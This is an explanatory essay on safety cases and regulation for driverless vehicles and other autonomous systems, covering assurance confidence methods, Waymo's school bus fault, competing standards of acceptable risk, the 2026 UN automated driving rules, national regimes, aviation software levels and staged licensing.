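A city official might reasonably ask for a single number to express how much confidence the whole case deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating such numbers, five of them based on networks of conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the pair altered the inventors' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results.

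For the shuttle, suppose an assessor has 95 percent confidence in each of the three sub-claims and in the side-claim that they cover every hazard. Multiplying the four figures gives 81 percent. If the company deletes the simulation branch, the three remaining figures give 86 percent, so removing evidence appears to make the shuttle safer. Large cases can get low results even when each claim may be well supported. For example, thirty claims at 95 percent each multiply to 21 percent.

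Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the earlier methods for trying to judge the logic of a case and the strength of its evidence at the same time. They check the logic first. Without the simulation branch, nothing in the shuttle's case shows that the shuttle detects pedestrians, so the case fails before anyone calculates a probability. In their own 2024 calculations, they multiplied the confidence figures or added the doubts, but in August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use. They have since developed methods that take more account of how the sub-claims support the parent claim.

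Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also preferred qualitative ways of judging confidence to numerical ones. An alternative is to count how many identified defeaters the developer has resolved, for example 18 out of 20. This count is easy to understand, but it gives a missing signature the same weight as a misted camera, and a developer can improve the score by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

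Different kinds of evidence can still strengthen each other. Littlewood and Strigini give a system that has run for *n* hours without failure an even chance of running for another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work showing that if engineers begin with 95 percent confidence that the system has no critical faults, the same record makes it likely to last another 10*n*. The initial confidence has to come from design analysis, proof and careful development. Their paper mainly concerns conventional systems such as flight controls, which developers understand almost completely. A company would find it much harder to justify that confidence in a shuttle that depends on a neural network.

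### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little experimental evidence that safety cases reduce harm. The practitioner interviews recorded how people gain confidence in a case, not whether the system later caused less harm. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well, though they have seen these cases flounder when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They also cite the safety record of commercial aircraft to justify how the industry certifies its planes. But developers of airliner software follow detailed standards, so this record is better evidence for disciplined engineering in general than for safety cases in particular.

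Testing directly whether safety cases improve safety would require many teams to develop the same system, some with a safety case and some without. Few companies would pay for that, and serious accidents would probably be too rare to compare. For now, the argument for safety cases rests mainly on reasoning. If the shuttle's braking assumption is written down, somebody at least has the chance to ask whether it holds in frost, while a folder of successful test reports might not prompt that question.

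### Keeping the case up to date

A software change can make a safety case wrong, even soon after its approval. Each sub-claim may depend on dozens of test results, and engineers have to find every result that the change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that this maintenance is largely manual, costly and prone to error.

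Their November 2025 paper automates part of the work for a simulated robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Engineers check the controller's logic with one model checker and use another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

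When an engineer saves a changed list of properties for PRISM to check, a plugin reruns PRISM, reads the results and regenerates the corresponding part of the safety case in GSN. It creates a claim for each property and links the claim to the formula and the result. Reviewers therefore don't have to wonder whether someone copied a probability from an earlier run. Engineers still have to link the results of the other model checker by hand. They also have to notice changes outside the properties, such as a battery that drains faster than the model assumes.

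The plugin cannot check whether a formula matches its English description. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. As printed, the formula requires only that the robot is eventually in cautious mode while radiation is at warning level. A robot that responded to one warning and ignored the next would satisfy it. A separate check in the other model checker covers the response to every reading, so the controller may well be correct. But regenerating the argument would repeat the mismatch every time, which is a good reason to have a person compare the formulas with the claims.

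In future work, Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to extend the method to cover operation and later updates. Monitors would reopen a claim when the robot's surroundings violated an assumption or confidence fell below a set level, such as 95 percent. Engineers would then decide which evidence to regenerate first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

Waymo's school bus fault shows what such links would have to do. When Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users' behaviour, a safety case would have had to flag the claim about stopped school buses for retesting to stay up to date. That would have been possible only if somebody had already linked the claim to the prediction software. For the shuttle, linking the braking assumption to a road temperature sensor would be simpler and probably more useful than recalculating the whole case.

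### What designers, testers and users get from the document

A safety case gives designers and testers a shared record of claims, evidence and unresolved doubts. A tester who can read all of it can see which assumptions the designers made and choose tests that might prove them wrong. It is much less useful to the shuttle's attendant, who has to decide whether to start the morning's first trip. The attendant needs to know the limits on speed and frost, which may be hard to find among hundreds of other claims.

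In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, argues for separate assurance cases for different audiences. He says that regulators want evidence of compliance with laws and standards, buyers want a safe product that is worth its price, and the public wants to know that it won't harm people who never bought it. Operators need suitable training and an interface as well as evidence. IEEE 7001 similarly sets different transparency levels for certifiers and users.

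A separate version of a safety case for the public could easily become publicity. Tate describes how American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service with the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother on board. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. A useful public version of the shuttle's safety case would be shorter than the tester's but would draw on the same evidence, including the assumption about frost.

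Tate also counts a system as trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. The shuttle's safety case should therefore include evidence that attendants notice frost and keep the shuttle in the depot, not just that they have been told to.

### What driverless-car companies publish

Some companies describe their safety methods publicly without publishing a complete safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how Waymo approaches testing and decides when its system is ready. In its data paper from the same year, Waymo says that no single method is sufficient and that it combines simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. It has since published mileage and crash data that outsiders can use to calculate its crash rates.

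*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) found that Waymo did not disclose its specific requirements for moving from test facilities to public roads or for removing safety drivers, or publish its release documents. Outsiders can see that Waymo's cars later had fewer crashes than human drivers, but not how much evidence the company required before the first driverless trip.

Zoox released a safety testing framework in 2026, after federal regulators allowed it to charge for rides. According to InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work*, the framework covers hardware, software and operations and is meant to trace failures to their causes. It was still unknown whether Zoox would publish the results. Waymo's crash record is therefore more useful than Zoox's framework to a passenger choosing between the two services, because a sound testing method can still produce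 a bad result.

Secrecy is most damaging when it hides acceptance criteria, assumptions, unresolved defeaters and failed tests. Companies have some reason to keep these secret, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help a competitor, an attacker or a lawyer suing them. Regulators can read such material in confidence, and UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to submit a safety case, but that doesn't give passengers or researchers access to it.

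The shuttle company could share much of the useful information without revealing much about its technology. It could publish the shuttle's speed limit, the weather in which the shuttle won't run, the maximum rate of interventions it allows and the number it has recorded, while keeping its code and training images private. The university could then check the shuttle's record against the company's own maximum, and a student waiting in the frost would know why the shuttle had not come.

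## The dispute over how much assurance is enough

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, so somebody has to decide what level of safety is acceptable. The main proposals for driverless cars are that they should crash less often than average drivers, drive as safely as a competent and careful driver, or pose no unreasonable risk to anyone. Some researchers would also put the cars on the road early, arguing that delay leads to more deaths. These proposals conflict when a fleet has far fewer crashes than human drivers but repeatedly passes stopped school buses, as Waymo's did in Austin.

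Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, 20 of them children at school buses. A driverless fleet that did all the driving would injure only 200, but 40 of them would be children at school buses. These figures are invented, and much worse for children than anything known about Waymo, which reported no collisions caused by its fault. The city could also route the fleet away from school buses, or suspend it while they are loading, when we assume 5 percent of all driving takes place.

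| Who drives | Injured at school buses | Injured elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Driverless fleet only | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Fleet, with human drivers during loading hours | 20 | 201 | 221 |
| Fleet, routed away from loading buses | Close to 0 | 160 | About 160 |

### Fewer crashes than average drivers

Under this standard, every injury counts equally and the fleet is compared with human driving. The fleet passes easily, with 200 injuries against 1,000. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view in 2017, when it made a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving a condition for licensing. The standard is also practical because outsiders can check it from crash records if the company publishes its mileage.

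The main objection is that a good total can hide an increased risk to one group. Children at school buses face twice their former risk, and they didn't choose to use the fleet. A supporter can reply that suspending the fleet during loading hours would prevent 20 injuries to children but cause 41 to other people. That is a serious argument against suspension, but not for leaving the fault alone, because routing cars away from the buses reduces both figures. If the fleet only has to beat human drivers, the company has no reason to look for this better option.

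The average crash rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers. If they do 10 percent of the driving and have 40 percent of the crashes, everyone else's crash rate is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds of the average. A fleet that crashes 20 percent less often than average would then still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

### A competent and careful driver

Courts already expect people to drive roughly as a competent and careful driver would. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the new UN rules use the same standard. The fleet seems to fall short of it, because a careful driver waits for a stopped school bus even when the road looks clear.

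Whether it really fails depends on how the regulator applies the standard. A regulator can specify how a careful driver would react and require the car to do at least as well. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes such a model driver for when another car cuts in ahead. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

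Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a car travelling at 10 metres per second cuts in ahead of it. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes, and by about another 9.5 metres before the two cars reach the same speed. If the other car cuts in more than 21 metres ahead, the model driver avoids a crash, so the automated car must avoid one too. If it cuts in closer, a crash can be acceptable.

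Comparison with a reference driver works well for sudden hazards, but when a school bus has stopped, the test is whether a driver obeys a rule, not how fast they brake. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance for the UN rules that would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, the proposal accepts both approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour. A company that assessed collisions using only a reference driver might therefore pass a fleet that would fail under a behaviour-based approach.

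### No unreasonable risk to anyone

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped lead the writing of UL 4600, argues that a low crash total isn't enough. He and the law professor William Widen hold that a company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person. Koopman's premise is that a benefit to one group doesn't make harm to another acceptable. The fleet fails both requirements because it doubles the risk to children and repeatedly does something for which a human driver would be fined.

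Koopman's standard and the average-driver standard give different results for the third row of the table. Somebody who wants the fewest injuries would refuse to suspend the fleet if that were the only remedy, because the total would rise from 200 to 221, but somebody who thinks children should not carry extra risk for other people's benefit would suspend it. More crash data would not settle this disagreement, although it might show that a better remedy exists.

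The best objection to Koopman's standard is that almost any fleet will look worse than human drivers for some group. If a regulator checks 20 groups, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers for every group has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one check. The regulator would need to choose the groups in advance and look for a cause when a check fails. In the school bus case, Waymo had traced the first violations to a change in its prediction software.

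"Unreasonable" also needs a definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, while experts were drafting guidance for the UN rules, the engineering society SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Under that proposal, a company could argue that one violation in thousands of bus encounters is too rare to matter. A regulator could answer that a violation could kill a child, while waiting for a bus is only a minor delay.

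### Early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to many avoidable deaths. They compared introducing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of the hundreds of possible futures they examined, and in some it saved more than half a million.

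A small example shows where such savings come from. Suppose driverless cars take over driving that would otherwise kill 4,000 people a year. They start 10 percent safer than human drivers and improve by 10 percentage points a year, so they save 400 lives in the first year, 800 in the second and 3,200 in the eighth. Waiting to deploy them until the ninth year, when they are 90 percent safer, would lose the 14,400 lives they could have saved in the first eight.

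The result depends on what happens after a bad early failure. If a scandal in the second year leads to a ban that lasts until the end of the twelfth, the early launch saves 1,200 lives but loses four years of savings at 3,600 lives a year, again 14,400 lives, so waiting would have been better. Cruise's withdrawal after its San Francisco crash shows that one event can stop a company, though the crash did not stop Waymo.

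A regulator also has to know that the cars are 10 percent safer. If they are 10 percent more dangerous, 400 more people die in the first year instead of 400 fewer. A difference that small takes billions of miles to measure, so the argument is much stronger for a fleet with a long and very good record than for a new company's first cars.

Under this view, the school bus fleet would stay in service while engineers fixed the fault. Waymo took much the same position when it refused to suspend service in Austin's school districts. But the case for launching early doesn't justify driving everywhere, because a company can launch and still keep its cars away from buses that are loading.

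### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and operate without unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Good average safety would therefore not be enough for the school bus fleet.

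The two sets have much the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. This regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to use it. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea follow. This regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.

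Regulation 185 was still a draft in the official notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), which gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be about 30 January 2027. Individual countries can also decline to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect in roughly one month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

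Global Technical Regulation 26 has no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each member country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. No carmaker has to comply until a country has finished that process.

Gardner, UN News and Inside Global Tech describe broadly the same duties for makers:

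| Area | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited system for finding and reducing risks over the whole life of the product |
| Test methods | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test tools are credible |
| Safety case | Give the authority claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough |
| Monitoring | Follow the system's performance in service and report significant safety events |
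| Data recording | Fit a device that stores safety-relevant data |
| Users | Manage the handover between person and system, and guard against foreseeable misuse |

Much depends on a separate guidance document, which the forum is due to consider in March 2027. It will not add obligations, but it will influence what assessors accept. Under the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, assessors would judge test coverage by the surroundings, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because no single list is enough. A maker that had tested every kind of weather and road could not claim good coverage if it had left out school buses.

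The draft guidance also says that user tests should include people like the system's intended users, not just engineers. If the system contributed to a crash during testing, the maker would have to find the root cause and show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

### What the UN rules leave open about users

Sharing information with users is one of the less settled parts of the UN rules. A car that drives itself on a motorway may have to return control to a person who is watching a film. Draft guidance suggests the car should continuously show the information the person needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting or the colour of the dashboard.

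In late September and early October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the handover. As GlobalAutoRegs reports, they pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They also thought readers could take it to mean the car must start a handover whenever the user asks, even if the user is not ready to drive.

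Under their proposals, the car would stop the film at the start of the handover and gradually reduce its control as the person took over. The person would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and respond appropriately to the handover, but could look at several relevant areas rather than just one. If the handover failed, the car would tell the person why. These are sensible tests of shared awareness because they check what the person does, not just whether a warning appeared.

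Remote workers raise a similar problem. Britain has proposed separate categories for those who only watch a fleet, those who advise a car, those who drive it and those who can disable its automated driving. It also suggested possible requirements for how a car should behave when it does not get the remote support it expects. In Austin in January, however, the car received a wrong answer from remote support. A rule about missing support would not have covered this, so makers would also need to show how often remote workers answer correctly and what the car does when their answer conflicts with its sensors.

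Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Its paper lists problems with these systems, including limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents. These problems could conflict with the draft guidance on crashes during testing. If engineers can't explain why a system hit something, they may only be able to show that the retrained system avoids hitting it in similar tests.

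The expert group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

### Auditing a process or setting a test

In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules also don't set a single performance figure (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

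Supporters of auditing argue that no fixed set of tests can represent the conditions on an open road, and that a company can tune its car to pass any test it has seen. An auditor can check how the company looks for hazards, including ones the regulator has not thought of. Supporters of fixed tests reply that a well-organised company can still build a bad car, and that two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same safety case, whereas a fixed test can apply the same standard to every company.

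The school bus fault shows what tests and audits are each good for. Waymo's cars stopped for the bus and then moved off too soon, so they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped. Before the fault appeared, few regulators would have thought to make the test bus wait for two minutes. Auditors might have helped by asking whether Waymo reran its school bus scenarios after changing how the software predicts other road users. Once the fault was known, a two-minute test became easy and useful, because a regulator could run it on every company's cars after every major update.

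Under the UN rules, an assessor can run "confirmatory tests" inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and may use simulation. The tests are better at checking the maker's claims than at measuring safety. If a car fails 2 percent of the relevant scenarios, an assessor who picks 30 at random has only a 45 percent chance of seeing a failure. But if the maker's simulator predicted a comfortable pass and the car barely stops in time on the track, the assessor has good reason to doubt the other simulations.

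Auditing also needs a clear link between each requirement and the way an assessor checks it. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Even with good judgement, assessors in different countries might fill these gaps differently, which is a problem because they are supposed to accept one another's approvals.

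Monitoring is meant to catch what audits and tests miss, so the choice of indicator matters. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it rates a crash as riskier than a normal drive about 88 percent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator would flag a car that passes a school bus on an empty road, so companies also have to count broken traffic rules.

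### The United States, California and China

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need government approval before selling them. Federal law also requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which courts have taken to mean tests that give the same result when repeated. A standard that required an official to judge whether a safety case was convincing would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, which helps explain why American regulators favour objective tests of driving competence.

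For now, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year, perhaps longer. GlobalAutoRegs lists driving competencies, safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders among the possible chapters. The last three correspond closely to the problems Waymo had in 2026. The guidance could describe what a good test looks like, but companies could ignore it.

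Some American officials favor performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The association of state motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), took this position in its comments on the UN draft.

California requires a company to get one permit to test its cars with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy them. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed that a light vehicle should cover at least 50,000 miles in a testing stage before moving to the next stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash only show that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate for police-reported crashes. The requirement can expose a car that is plainly not ready, but most of the argument for safety has to rest on other evidence.

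Since July 2026, a California law has also let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before then, officers couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The notices are useful evidence because they record illegal driving whether or not anybody is hurt. If a fleet illegally passed ten school buses without a collision, its crash rate would not rise, but the DMV could receive ten notices.

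China has gone furthest towards combining an audit with compulsory tests. It published its standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legally binding minimum for selling a vehicle. The standard covers cars, buses and goods vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a person ready to take over, but not automated parking. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

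The standard requires makers to manage safety throughout the product's life and to run simulation, field and road tests, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. The March 2026 version described in IGARR's *China* (2026) also provided for a safety case assessment and separate conformity tests. China's delegate told the UN group that the national rule built on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions.

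A company that wants to sell the same car in Europe and China can probably reuse much of its safety case, but it will also have to pass China's tests. If a car with an approved safety case fails one of those tests, regulators everywhere will have some evidence of how sound the approval was.

### Aviation ties the effort to the severity of failure

Civil aviation does not demand the same evidence for every part of an aircraft. Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed, and the answer determines how much work they must do. For large aircraft, the usual targets and the number of objectives in the software standard DO-178C are:

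| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | No target | E | 0 |

If this method were applied to driverless cars, the school bus function would face strict requirements from the start, because the worst effect of passing a loading bus is the death of a child. Engineers would have to develop the function rigorously and produce strong evidence, even if no car had ever hit anyone while passing a loading bus.

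The method is harder to apply to a whole car, since almost every driving decision can kill somebody. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, engineers therefore also consider how often the dangerous situation occurs and whether the driver could control it. Without a driver, they can't assume that a person will step in, so many functions need stricter treatment than the same functions in an ordinary car.

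DO-178C is hard to apply to neural networks. At level A, engineers must trace the code to requirements and show that their tests have exercised its logic thoroughly. A few runs can exercise nearly all of a network's code but reveal little about how it responds to other inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which puts more emphasis on checking the data, the training and the network's performance on new inputs. In November 2025 EASA published proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment.

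EASA also distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person and AI that acts more independently. It began with the first two. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that are trained and then frozen from systems that keep learning in service. It starts with frozen systems because their behaviour does not change after approval. Both agencies are postponing the hardest cases, which is easier for them than for road regulators because driverless cars are already in service.

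### Weapons, independent testers and licensing in stages

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets the US military's rules for autonomous weapons but gives no acceptable failure rate. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic tests, including tests against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve most of the weapons it covers before development and again before use.

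The directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. It gives duties to designers, testers and operators, but its terms "appropriate" and "realistic" leave much to the judgment of the people who assess the evidence.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, less than half its previous staff of 94. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still test their own systems, but fewer outsiders can now question a service that wants its new weapon approved. This can weaken assurance even if the requirements for evidence stay the same.

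Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses have proposed spreading assurance over a system's life and licensing the system in stages, much as a learner driver gains privileges. Testers would allow a narrow use, collect evidence from it, and then decide whether to allow more. For example, a robotaxi licence might exclude streets with loading school buses until the company had recorded 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation, either on a track or with a safety driver. By the rule of three, that record would put the violation rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, if the encounters were realistic and the software had not changed.

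Staged licensing partly avoids the choice between launching early and waiting, because the cars can save lives on familiar streets while engineers work on harder ones. Somebody must still decide how large each stage should be. Suppose a fleet has had no serious failure so far and the regulator wants a 90 percent chance that the next stage will also be free of one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, each stage can then add only a ninth of the miles driven so far, and going from 1 million to 100 million miles would take 44 stages. If the regulator accepts a 50 percent chance, the fleet can double its miles at each stage and reach 100 million in seven.

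Proofs, track tests, the record of a similar system, or evidence that the likely failures are mild could justify larger steps. Regulators also need to be able to move a system back a stage when a new fault appears. California did this in November 2026 when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them stay on city streets, where they had a much longer record.
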